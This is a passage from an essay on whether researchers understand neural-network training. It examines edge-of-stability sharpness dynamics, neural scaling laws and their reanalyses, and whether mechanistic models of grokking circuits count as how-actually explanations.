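Classical analyses approximate the loss near the current weights by a quadratic, which has the same curvature everywhere. If the sharpness never exceeds *S*, they guarantee that a step lowers the loss by at least η(2 − η*S*)/2 times the squared length of the gradient. With η at 0.02 and *S* at 110, that quantity is negative, so the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall, and on the quadratic itself the weights would diverge exponentially. This naturally suggested that gradient descent works because the sharpness stays below the threshold of 2/η.

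The first part of the classical prediction holds. In one run with a learning rate of 0.01, the weights began to oscillate in the sharpest direction once the sharpness passed 200. The oscillation grew for about 215 steps, until the loss spiked. Then the loss started falling again, which the quadratic model cannot explain.

Practitioners also can't easily avoid the problem by using a smaller learning rate. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a standard image network with steps too small to cause oscillation, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Keeping sharpness below the threshold throughout training would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is only 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

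### Self-stabilisation

The explanation also needs the third derivative of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes from place to place. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) showed that this change in curvature causes the oscillation to reduce the sharpness that produced it.

The loss surface can be pictured as a valley that narrows in one direction along its floor and widens in the other. At a distance *x* up either wall, the loss is ½*Sx*² higher than on the floor, and this excess is smaller where the valley is wider. Each downhill step therefore moves the weights slightly towards the wide end as well as across the valley. The movement across the valley reverses at every step, but the movement along it is always towards the wide end because it depends on *x*², which is the same on both walls. This movement towards the wide end is negligible while the oscillation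 is small but becomes strong once the oscillation is large.

A loss with two variables is enough to reproduce the cycle. Let *y* be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 100, and let the loss be

½(100 + *y*)*x*² − 50*y*

The last term stands in for the rest of the network's loss, which falls as the weights move to sharper places. With a learning rate of 0.02, each step turns *x* into −(1 + 0.02*y*)*x* and adds 1 − 0.01*x*² to *y*. These are Damian and colleagues' simplified equations with round numbers put in. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 gives:

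| Step | Size of the oscillation | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 109.8 |
| 17 | 10.9 | 115.0 |
| 20 | 23.5 | 111.4 |
| 22 | 32.8 | 99.6 |
| 24 | 25.9 | 80.2 |
| 26 | 7.7 | 73.1 |

While the oscillation is small, the sharpness rises by about 1 per step. Once the sharpness passes the threshold of 100, the oscillation grows, and when it exceeds 10 it lowers the sharpness faster than the last term raises it. When the sharpness falls below 100 again, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness starts rising again. In continuous time, a change of variables turns these equations into the predator-prey equations from ecology.

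Damian and colleagues compared a fuller version of the equations with real training in a three-layer fully connected network and a three-layer convolutional network, both on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and in a two-layer transformer on sentences labelled by sentiment. The equations closely matched the measured loss and sharpness. In the real networks, the swings shrank after a few cycles to a steady oscillation of the size the theory predicts (10 in the example above).

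The analysis in *Self-Stabilization* covers only the period when a single direction is unstable. In practice, other directions soon reach the threshold too, and the motion becomes much more erratic. The paper also assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) objects that two assumptions in this type of four-stage analysis are hard to verify: progressive sharpening, and the existence of a well-behaved set of stable weights for the trajectory to follow. Damian and colleagues checked most of their assumptions numerically on the networks they used, so the objection mainly concerns how far the theorem applies beyond those networks.

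### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, stopped trying to follow individual oscillations and asked where the weights go on average. With one unstable direction, the derivation has five steps:

1. Split the weights into a smooth path and an oscillation around it that averages to zero.
2. Average the gradient over the oscillation. The part that throws the weights back and forth cancels. The part that lowers the sharpness survives, with a strength proportional to the average of *x*², written σ².
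3. Find σ². At the threshold the sharpness stays level on average, so the downward push must equal the upward pull, which gives σ² = 2α/β. Here α measures how strongly moving downhill on the loss raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's own gradient.
4. Put σ² into an equation for the smooth path, d*w*/d*t* = −η(∇*L* + ½σ²∇*S*), where ∇*L* and ∇*S* are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness. Below the threshold, σ² is zero.
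5. Start this path, the central flow, from the same weights as a real training run, and compare the two.

In the two-variable example, α is 50 and β is 1, so σ² is 100. The example also shows why it can be possible to predict an average without predicting each swing. Each step changes the sharpness by 1 − 0.01*x*². Over any stretch that ends with the sharpness back where it started, those changes add up to zero, so the average of *x*² must be 100 however irregular the swings are.

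When several directions are unstable, a matrix describing the size and orientation of the oscillations replaces σ². Cohen, Damian and colleagues require that no curvature rise past the threshold, that the oscillations lie only in directions where the curvature is at the threshold, and that the matrix be a valid covariance matrix. Only one matrix meets all three conditions.

### How close the match is

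They tested the method on gradient descent and on two optimisers that adapt their step sizes during training, RMSProp and a simplified version with one step size for all weights. They used small networks with six different architectures. Three image networks (a plain convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer) learned part of CIFAR-10, and three sequence networks (an LSTM, a transformer and a Mamba) learned to sort. They trained each one with both mean squared error loss and cross-entropy loss.

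In most settings, the real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout training. They were much farther from gradient flow, the standard smooth approximation, which ignores oscillations. That comparison is weak evidence for the central flow, since theorists already knew that gradient flow fails at the edge of stability. The agreement on quantities that weren't used in the derivation is more impressive. In a vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 200 at about step 2,900, and the curvature in a second direction reached 200 at about step 3,600. Later, when three directions were oscillating erratically, the theory still correctly predicted the average squared size of the oscillation in each. It also correctly predicted that the average training loss would be higher than the loss on the smooth path, by σ²/η when one direction oscillates.

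The sizes of the oscillations are evidence for the central flow, since nobody tuned anything to obtain them. They put the theory at the top grade of agreement, that of measured values. Cohen, Damian and colleagues took the plateau from experiments and imposed it in the third step, so it doesn't count as evidence for the theory.

However, the theory does not derive α, β or the unstable directions from the architecture and the data. A computer has to re-estimate them from the network's loss at every point along the path, which requires third derivatives and is feasible only for small networks on small datasets. Computing the central flow takes more computation than the training it describes, so it has no advantage over running the training as a way to forecast the result.

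Unlike that recalculation, it gives people a short equation they can reason with. The equation implies that the loss on the smooth path never rises, although the real loss repeatedly does. It also separates two effects of the learning rate, which sets both the speed of travel and the ceiling on sharpness. Anyone who understands this can predict that lowering the learning rate at the edge of stability will raise the ceiling, and that the sharpness will start to climb again. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues had already seen this happen when they cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run.

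The optimiser RMSProp divides the learning rate by the square root of a running average of each weight's squared slopes. According to the central flow, at large learning rates, doubling the learning rate also doubles the oscillations. That quadruples the running average, so the actual steps stay the same size. The learning rate still matters because larger oscillations push the weights harder towards flat regions, where RMSProp takes bigger steps. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed this push from the equations, the path led into sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly.

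### Where the central flow fails

The approximation gets worse as the learning rate increases. At very high rates, real training sometimes diverges partway through, which never happens in the central flow. Large spikes can also push the real weights off the predicted path, and in some problems the curvature changes in ways that third derivatives do not capture. Both failures are more common with cross-entropy than with mean squared error, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for the difference. The theory also does not yet cover momentum.

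The theory works less well for ReLU units, which is a more serious problem because they are so widely used. The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. In experiments that gradually changed a network's units from a smooth function to ReLU, the predictions became less accurate.

Even where the central flow works well, it holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, whereas in real runs the sharpness first overshoots and oscillates around that value, and it can settle slightly above. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the size of the oscillation follows its own equation and therefore lags behind the sharpness. This model reproduces the overshoot and the fading oscillations, though not perfectly. In a test on a convolutional network, both flows tracked gradient descent, but their weights stayed closer to each other than to the real ones. There is little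 reason to prefer either flow for predicting where training ends up, but the alternative is better suited to studying the first few hundred steps at the threshold.

The derivation also lacks a proof, as its inventors acknowledge. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls it heuristic and, under what it terms the sharp valley assumption, recovers the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent. This result makes it less likely that the numerical match is a coincidence, but which real networks come close enough to that limit remains to be shown.

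### Why the sharpness rises

In the two-variable example, the sharpness rises because the loss includes the term −50*y*, which was added by hand. The loss of a real network has no such term, yet its sharpness usually rises too, and none of the work described so far explains why.

Very simple networks show how progressive sharpening can happen. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, both starting at 1, and is trained to turn an input of 1 into 9, with half the squared error as its loss. Both weights have to grow to 3. The sharpness starts at 8, dips, and then rises to 18, because each weight magnifies the effect of changing the other. Simon and colleagues note that theorists have proved progressive sharpening for deep linear networks, which only multiply and add.

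*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for a tiny network with a ReLU, given a learning rate of at least 0.9 and starting weights in a narrow range. In this network, the cause is instead that the examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, where the loss function bends most. In Sullivan's terms these are how-possibly explanations, and they already differ on the mechanism.

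Experiments suggest what a how-actually explanation would have to cover. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) lists three things that increase progressive sharpening: more training data, more layers and larger batches. It leaves out width because the findings on width conflict. In the infinite-width limit where the neural tangent kernel is exact, the Hessian hardly changes, so there is no progressive sharpening. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) accordingly links progressive sharpening to feature learning, which the kernel leaves out. The connection is promising but doesn't yet yield a rate of increase for any particular network. Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, wrote in 2026 that a quantitative explanation for realistic nonlinear networks "remains to be found".

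### Mini-batches

The other large gap is mini-batch training, which is what people use in practice. There the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues could not predict its level from the training settings. It tends to be lower when the batches are smaller or the learning rate is higher, so something still limits it. Damian and colleagues suggested that the random choice of examples might push the weights towards flatter regions, in addition to the push from instability.

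Extending the central flow to mini-batch training is difficult because random steps may not oscillate around any single smooth path. Cohen, Damian and colleagues raise the possibility of an equation that predicts the loss curve or the network's outputs but not the weights, which would be a lower standard than the one they met for full batches. Researchers are working on the mini-batch case, which is the subject of *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, but Simon and colleagues' review of the field still described the success of central flows as a full-batch result. It is too early to say that the account covers ordinary training.

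Whether researchers understand the behaviour of sharpness therefore depends on which contrast they want explained. For small, smooth networks trained on full batches, they can explain why sharpness stops near 100 instead of continuing to 2,000, and they can calculate the size of the oscillations that stop it. They cannot explain why it rose to 100 instead of staying at 6. The close numerical agreement does not help explain the rise. The central flow uses the strength of the upward pull measured from the network at every point, so it would match the real trajectory equally well whatever caused that pull.

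## Accurate formulas whose cause is unknown

The central flow does not explain why sharpness rises, but it does contain the mechanism that stops the rise. A scaling law is a formula with no mechanism, usually a power law, that relates a network's loss to its size, its training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers obtain scaling laws by fitting curves to measurements, and developers of language networks use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Agreement with measurements is not enough for understanding, because researchers have these formulas and still do not understand why loss falls as networks grow.

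### Extrapolating from small networks

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting the embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers). With plenty of data, the loss of a network with *N* weights was close to

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Each doubling of the size multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is about 0.95.

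| Weights | Loss from the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 |

The last row is an extrapolation to about 67 times the size of Kaplan and colleagues' largest network. The formula can't hold for every *N*, because it has the loss approaching zero as *N* grows, and nobody can predict every next word of a text. They saw no sign of the loss levelling off but accepted that it eventually must.

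Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that remains however large the network or its training set. All five constants are free parameters, fitted to more than 400 networks of up to about 16 billion weights.

They then made a risky extrapolation well outside the range of the fit. An existing network, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. The fits implied that a network a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text, would do better with roughly the same computation. The fitted formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for the smaller network. They trained the smaller network, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The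 prediction was novel, but the comparison mainly tested which network was better, rather than by how much.

### Conflicting advice from two good fits

Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, a larger network must be trained on less text. The best split is where moving 1% from data to size no longer changes the loss. Under the five-constant formula, the best size is proportional to the budget raised to the power β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier estimated it at 0.73.

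| Budget grows | 2020 advice | 2022 advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | size × 5.4, data × 1.9 | size × 3.2, data × 3.2 |
| 1,000-fold | size × 155, data × 6.5 | size × 32, data × 32 |

Developers who followed the 2020 advice built larger and larger networks and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the discrepancy on the learning rate, which the 2020 experiments had not lowered in step with the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this suspicion with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected its set-up one step at a time:

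| Set-up | Exponent for the best size |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.86 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.70 |
| Also a shorter warmup for small networks | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, learning rate constant | 0.52 |

Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 experiments used the same warmup length for every network. For the small networks, warmup lasted about as long as their entire optimal training run, so they needed extra data to get past it. Lowering the learning rate after warmup, which was originally thought to explain the discrepancy, made little difference. The last row of the table matches the 2022 result even though the learning rate was never lowered.

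Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy between the two laws to leaving out the embeddings. By their formula, embeddings make up about half of a network that has ten million other weights but only 1% of one that has ten billion, so omitting them distorts small networks most. They trained five tiny networks, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every weight and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The two reanalyses disagree about how much the counting matters, partly because they start from different 2020 figures. Kaplan and colleagues read 0.88 directly off their runs, then corrected it to 0.73 for the effects of batch size.

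In Porian and colleagues' experiments, two straight lines on logarithmic axes each fit their runs with an *R*² of 0.998, though one had an exponent of 0.86 and the other 0.52. Without a known mechanism, even a formula that fits this well doesn't show which details of the experiment its exponent depends on. Here they included the length of the warmup.

### What free parameters can absorb

Five constants can't be adjusted to fit any 400 results whatever, so the close fit in 2022 is real evidence about the shape of the curve. It is much weaker evidence about the constants, because an error in one can hide an error in another. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, partly reconstructed the 2022 data and fitted the same formula again. Pearce and Song list both sets of constants, which makes it easy to compare them:

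| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Loss with 1 billion weights, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |

For the small network, the two versions agree to two decimal places because the higher floor in one offsets the slower fall in the other. For Chinchilla, they differ by 0.05, as large as the advantage over Gopher that the 2022 constants predicted.

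The advice has held up better than the constants. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the 2022 data from the published plot and found a confidence interval for the exponent over forty times wider than the one reported, though still centred on about 0.50. The narrow interval reappeared when each repeated fit used the common shortcut of starting from the finished fit instead of from scratch. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) changed the original analysis in various ways and also confirmed the advice.

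Long extrapolations are less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of runs, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training budget, the fits' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that difference arose because the standard method didn't find the best constants, leaving errors 2% to 180% above the lowest achievable. But on synthetic data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed 75-fold.

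Using fewer free parameters does not solve the problem by itself. The 2020 formula for model size has only two, partly because it leaves out the floor on loss. Pearce and Song attribute part of the error in the 2020 relation between loss and computation to the same omission.

### Three explanations of one curve

Researchers have proposed several causes for the power law in size. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, attribute it to the dimension of the data. If the inputs vary in only *d* independent ways, a network with *N* weights can divide the space of inputs into cells whose width shrinks as *N*^(−1/*d*). If the network approximates the right answer by a flat patch in each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss is the squared error, so it is proportional to the fourth power of the width and falls as *N*^(−4/*d*).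 Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relation in experiments where networks imitated random "teacher" networks, which allowed them to choose *d*.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead suppose that a network's abilities consist of separate skills, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the *k*-th most common skill occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), and the number of skills learned is proportional to *N*, then the loss from the skills not yet learned is proportional to *N*^(−α). When they automatically sorted a language network's behaviour into skills, they tentatively found that the frequencies roughly followed this distribution.

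*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that the limit is the number of dimensions a network has for representing features, such as words or concepts. The network represents each feature as a direction in a space with as many dimensions as its width. When there are many more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap and interfere with one another. The average squared overlap is about 1 divided by the width, so the loss should halve when the width doubles. The paper's toy network behaved this way whether or not the features' frequencies followed a power law. Four families of open language networks roughly matched the prediction.

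All three can reproduce the curve, as the values they need show:

| Explanation | Needed for an exponent of 0.34 (2022) | Needed for 0.076 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the data | *d* of about 12 | *d* of about 53 |
| Skills in order of frequency | Frequency falls as *k*^−1.34 | Frequency falls as *k*^−1.076 |
| Features sharing dimensions | Weights grow as width cubed | Weights grow as width to the 13th power |

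Without a separate measurement of *d* or of the skill frequencies, the explanations in the first two rows can fit any exponent. The explanation based on shared dimensions is less flexible. If designers deepen a network in proportion to its width, the number of weights grows roughly as the width cubed, which gives an exponent of 1/3. That is close to 0.34 but far from 0.076, so the match depends on fitting a formula with a floor. The explanations also overlap. When Liu and colleagues made their toy network represent only the most common features, the loss depended on the feature frequencies, much as it does in the explanation based on skills.

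Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the curve of loss against size, so they need other measurements. They can, for example, train on data that lacks the supposed cause. Cagnetta and colleagues, whose own theory comes next, cite experiments on random walks on graphs in which the loss followed a power law although the data had no explicit power-law structure. The skills account has difficulty explaining this result unless the data contain a hidden power law.

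One way to test a proposed cause is to compare how loss falls with model size and with the number of training steps. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, a size exponent of α implies a step exponent of α/(1 + α). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) contrasts this with a "domino" model, in which each skill starts only when the previous one is finished and the two exponents are equal. It finds the domino model more in line with published results but doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling. With the 2020 size exponent of 0.076, the predicted step exponent is 0.071 under the first model and 0.076 under the domino model. The fitted step exponent was about 0.76, roughly ten times either prediction.

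### Deriving an exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated how fast loss should fall with more data, using two measured properties of the text and no free parameters in the exponent. The argument runs as follows:

1. Tokens that are further apart in a text are less correlated. At a distance of *n* tokens, the correlation falls as *n*^(−β).
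2. In a sample of *P* tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√*P*. A network can't tell weaker ones from noise, so it can use only the last *n*\* tokens, where *n*\* grows as *P*^(1/(2β)).
3. The next token becomes less uncertain as the reader takes more of the preceding text into account. The uncertainty approaches its floor as *n*^(−γ).
4. Putting *n*\* in place of *n* gives a loss above the floor that falls as *P*^(−γ/(2β)).

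| Text | β | γ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short machine-written stories) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Ten times the data should therefore remove about 35% of the excess loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on both and measured the exponents. The 95% intervals overlapped the predicted ranges for fits to all 8 points they used on the articles, and for fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points on the stories.

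For the articles, overlap is a fairly easy test because the predicted range is wide, from 0.116 to 0.166. A harder test is whether the separate loss curves for predictions from 1, 2, 3 or more preceding tokens fall on top of one another once each is rescaled by the right powers of *n*, as the theory implies they should. They did, and for most networks the match visibly worsened when the researchers moved β outside its error range. The exception was a Llama-style network on the stories. Its curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, which would imply an exponent of 0.23 to 0.27, yet its overall loss was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this mismatch.

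The claim of "no free parameters" also needs qualifying. Counting word sequences to find γ directly would take far too much text, so the researchers estimated it from the losses of trained networks. The estimates agreed across quite different architectures, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For the articles, the correlations follow two different power laws. The researchers reasonably chose the one for distances below about 32 tokens, because their networks' useful context fell in that range.

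The theory also assumes that a network quickly learns to exploit everything within its useful context. The researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernels. They tested the theory on contexts of a few tens of tokens, whereas large language networks train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 or more. The theory concerns data, so it could be right without settling which of the three explanations of size is correct.

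### A theorem about the wrong kind of loss

In a harder case, researchers can derive a formula that matches well, but the derivation's central assumption is that the loss is convex, which is false for neural networks. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl but not a landscape with several valleys.

In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied a theorem about convex losses to language networks of up to 210 million weights, even though the losses of such networks are not convex. They compared learning-rate schedules, including the cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, and another popular schedule, which keeps the rate constant until a "cooldown" to zero near the end. With the second schedule,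 the loss drops suddenly when the cooldown starts.

The theorem gives an upper limit on how far the loss can be from its minimum after *T* steps. With the best constant learning rate, the limit is

(*DG*/√*T*) × √(1 + *H*)

where *D* is here the distance from the starting weights to the solution, *G* is the largest typical gradient, and *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(*T* − 1). The second factor grows slowly, from about 3.5 at 50,000 steps to 4.1 at 5 million. If the last 20% of the run is a cooldown, a factor of about 2.7 replaces it at both lengths. Plotted over a run, this limit closely resembles the measured loss curves, including the sudden drop.

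The resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks. An upper limit is compatible with any loss below it, so the theorem doesn't strictly predict a curve even for convex losses. *D* and *G* are also unknown for a real network, and the plots set both to 1. A more standard limit, on the best loss reached so far, doesn't look like the measured curves. The drop stands out only if the gradients are assumed not to shrink towards zero. Choosing the theorem and the assumption that give the right shape makes a match easier to get, as a free parameter would, even though nobody fitted a number here.

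Schaipp and colleagues were therefore right to use the theorem to make predictions. It implies that the best learning rate for a schedule that declines throughout is roughly double the best rate for one with a 20% cooldown. In a network of 124 million weights this was almost exactly right, and the final loss improved from 2.966 to 2.954. The theorem also implies that if a run is extended to twice its length, the learning rate should be cut to 0.525 of its value for the added part. This cut lowered the loss by about 0.01, which would otherwise have taken about 6% more training. The loss dropped at the cut, as predicted, but then fell more slowly than the theorem implied.

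These results support using the theorem to choose schedules. They also show that the sudden drop doesn't require anything specific to language or networks, since it appears in a convex problem with two variables. They don't show that a network's loss is convex, or even nearly convex along the path of training, though Schaipp and colleagues mention evidence for the latter. The theorem also can't explain differences between optimisers, because it covers plain gradient descent on random samples, while most of the experiments used AdamW.

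To meet Batterman and Rice's standard for minimal models, someone would have to show that the lack of convexity makes no difference to a schedule's effect. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain the match. They suspect that the relevant feature shared by the two cases is gradients that do not shrink to zero. If so, a better theorem would assume only that feature, not convexity. For now, the convex account is a how-possibly explanation whose predictions are unusually accurate.

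### Laws that came before their causes

Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to simple empirical laws of physics, such as Kepler's and Boyle's. Kepler found in 1619 that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 1.524^1.5, or 1.88, Earth years, which matches observation. Kepler did not have a correct explanation for the law. Newton explained it in 1687 by deriving it from gravity.

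The derivation of Kepler's law also showed that the constant in the law depends on the mass of the sun, so Jupiter's moons obey the same law with a different constant. It showed too that planets should depart slightly from the law because they attract one another. Someone with only Kepler's law couldn't calculate how long the year would be if the sun were heavier. Similarly, someone with only a scaling law can't predict how its exponent would change for another kind of text. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts this change, at least for small networks on two datasets.

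Boyle's law, published in 1662, resembles today's scaling laws more closely, because it too had rival explanations. At a fixed temperature, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Newton proved that a gas would behave this way if its particles stood still and each repelled its neighbours with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli derived the same law from moving particles that strike the walls. Both derivations are valid, so better measurements of pressure and volume could not have shown which explanation was right, but other kinds of evidence did. In 1860, for example, James Clerk Maxwell deduced from moving particles that a gas should be equally viscous at different densities, which surprised him, and experiments confirmed it.

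Scaling laws are less general than Kepler's and Boyle's laws, whose exponents are simple numbers that hold for every planet and, to a good approximation, every ordinary gas. The exponent of a scaling law depends on the training text, on which weights the researcher counts, and on whether the formula includes a floor for the loss.

The argument also draws only on laws that turned out to have a cause. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode promoted a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. With the Earth's distance as the unit, it was 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^*n*. It gave 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and astronomers found Uranus at 19.2 in 1781. It gave 2.8 for a gap between Mars and Jupiter, and they found Ceres at 2.77 in 1801. But in 1846 they found Neptune at 30.1, where the formula gives 38.8, and no explanation of the formula has ever won general acceptance.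 Scaling laws rest on hundreds of training runs instead of a handful of planets, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat them, so coincidence is much less likely to explain them. Still, the Titius–Bode formula had also passed two tests on objects that were unknown when it was published.

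## Whether the parts of the model exist in the network

Newton derived Boyle's law by assuming that the particles of a gas are stationary, and Bernoulli derived it by assuming that they move. The particles do move, so many philosophers would say that Bernoulli explained the law and Newton did not. On their view, a model explains a phenomenon only if its parts, and the relations between them, correspond to something in the system it describes. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this condition to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a network computes from its weights and internal values. The paper counts an explanation as valid only if it refers to real entities inside the network and traces a causal chain from them to the behaviour.

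### Possible and actual mechanisms

The philosopher Carl Craver applied the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations to mechanisms in "When Mechanistic Models Explain" (2006). For him, a how-actually model describes the parts and activities that actually produce a phenomenon, not just ones that could produce it. How-plausibly models fall in between, and fit what scientists already know about the system.

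One of Craver's cases is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical impulse in a nerve. To fit their measurements, they made the flow of potassium through the cell membrane proportional to *n*⁴, where *n* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the voltage. One way to read this is that four particles must all be in place before potassium can pass, and each is in place independently with probability *n*. The equations predicted the impulse very well, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this success was no evidence for the particles. Biologists later found, from a different kind of evidence, that the particles do have a counterpart in the membrane, where potassium passes through channels built from four subunits that each respond to voltage.

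Other philosophers give false assumptions a larger role. Michael Weisberg's "Three Kinds of Idealization" (2007) separates distortions that scientists introduce to make a calculation possible, and hope to remove later, from those they intend to keep. A minimalist model keeps only the factors that make a difference. For example, a standard derivation of Boyle's law assumes that gas molecules never collide with one another. They collide constantly, but the collisions make no difference to the law. Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), arguing that such falsehoods contribute to understanding because they reveal a causal pattern that a fuller description would obscure.

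The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Craver doesn't ask a model to mention every detail, and Potochnik still wants the causal pattern to be real. In practice, evaluating a model of training means identifying which of its false statements concern the causal pattern itself.

### Looking for the two circuits

Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking has two main parts, a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Varma what they correspond to in an actual network. Filan had tried two interpretations, and neither worked. If the circuits are separate sets of connections, signals should leak between them and spoil what each one computes. If they are two complete settings of the weights, and training moves gradually from one to the other, their outputs should not combine as the theory assumes. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two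 weights triples the input when the weights are 1 and 3, or 3 and 1, but quadruples it halfway between those settings, where both weights are 2.

Varma answered by separating the theory from its implementation. In the theory, the circuits are independent, each has its own norm, and they interact only when the network adds their logits. He called this "completely unrealistic" but said the theory still makes pretty good predictions. Real circuits do not occupy separate weights. When a network memorises and later generalises, much of its norm comes from the same weights in both stages, far more than expected by chance. He thinks this is probably because some weights happen to start out large and both solutions build on them.

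Circuits also don't stay fixed while training scales them up or down, as the theory assumes they do. Varma expects circuits to compete for weights and to change into other circuits of the same family. He also pointed out that a network with spare capacity can strengthen a circuit with a smaller parameter norm by copying it than by scaling it up. Under the theory's power law, this holds only when κ is below 2, which is also the condition for a mixture of circuits to have a smaller parameter norm than a single circuit.

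So the theory isn't a how-actually account of where the circuits are. A defender can say that location doesn't matter, just as collisions between molecules don't matter to Boyle's law, because training favours the generalising circuit for producing the same logits with less norm. I find this only partly convincing. Efficiency, the theory's central quantity, depends on how much of the norm belongs to each circuit, and there is no obvious way to divide a weight's contribution when both circuits use it. Varma and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring efficiency in networks that only memorised or only generalised, but their figures may not hold when the circuits share weights.

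The circuits are easier to find in the network's outputs. For addition on the 113-hour clock, Varma and colleagues attribute the part of the logits that follows a particular wave pattern to the generalising circuit. They attribute the rest to memorisation because they hypothesise that no third family of circuits matters much. They could separate the two because other researchers had already worked out how such a network adds.

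### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues claimed to have read the whole algorithm out of a one-layer transformer's weights. Conceptually, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, the network represents numbers as rotations and then combines the rotations. On the three-hour clock, 0, 1 and 2 sit at 0°, 120° and 240°. To add 2 and 2:

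1. Replace each number with the cosine and sine of its angle. For 240° these are −0.5 and −0.87.
2. Combine them with the standard identities. The cosine of the summed angle is cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Its sine is sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y* = 0.87. These values belong to 120°.
3. Give each possible answer a logit equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The answer "1" gets 1, and the other two get −0.5 each.

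The wrap-round takes care of itself, because 480° and 120° are the same direction.

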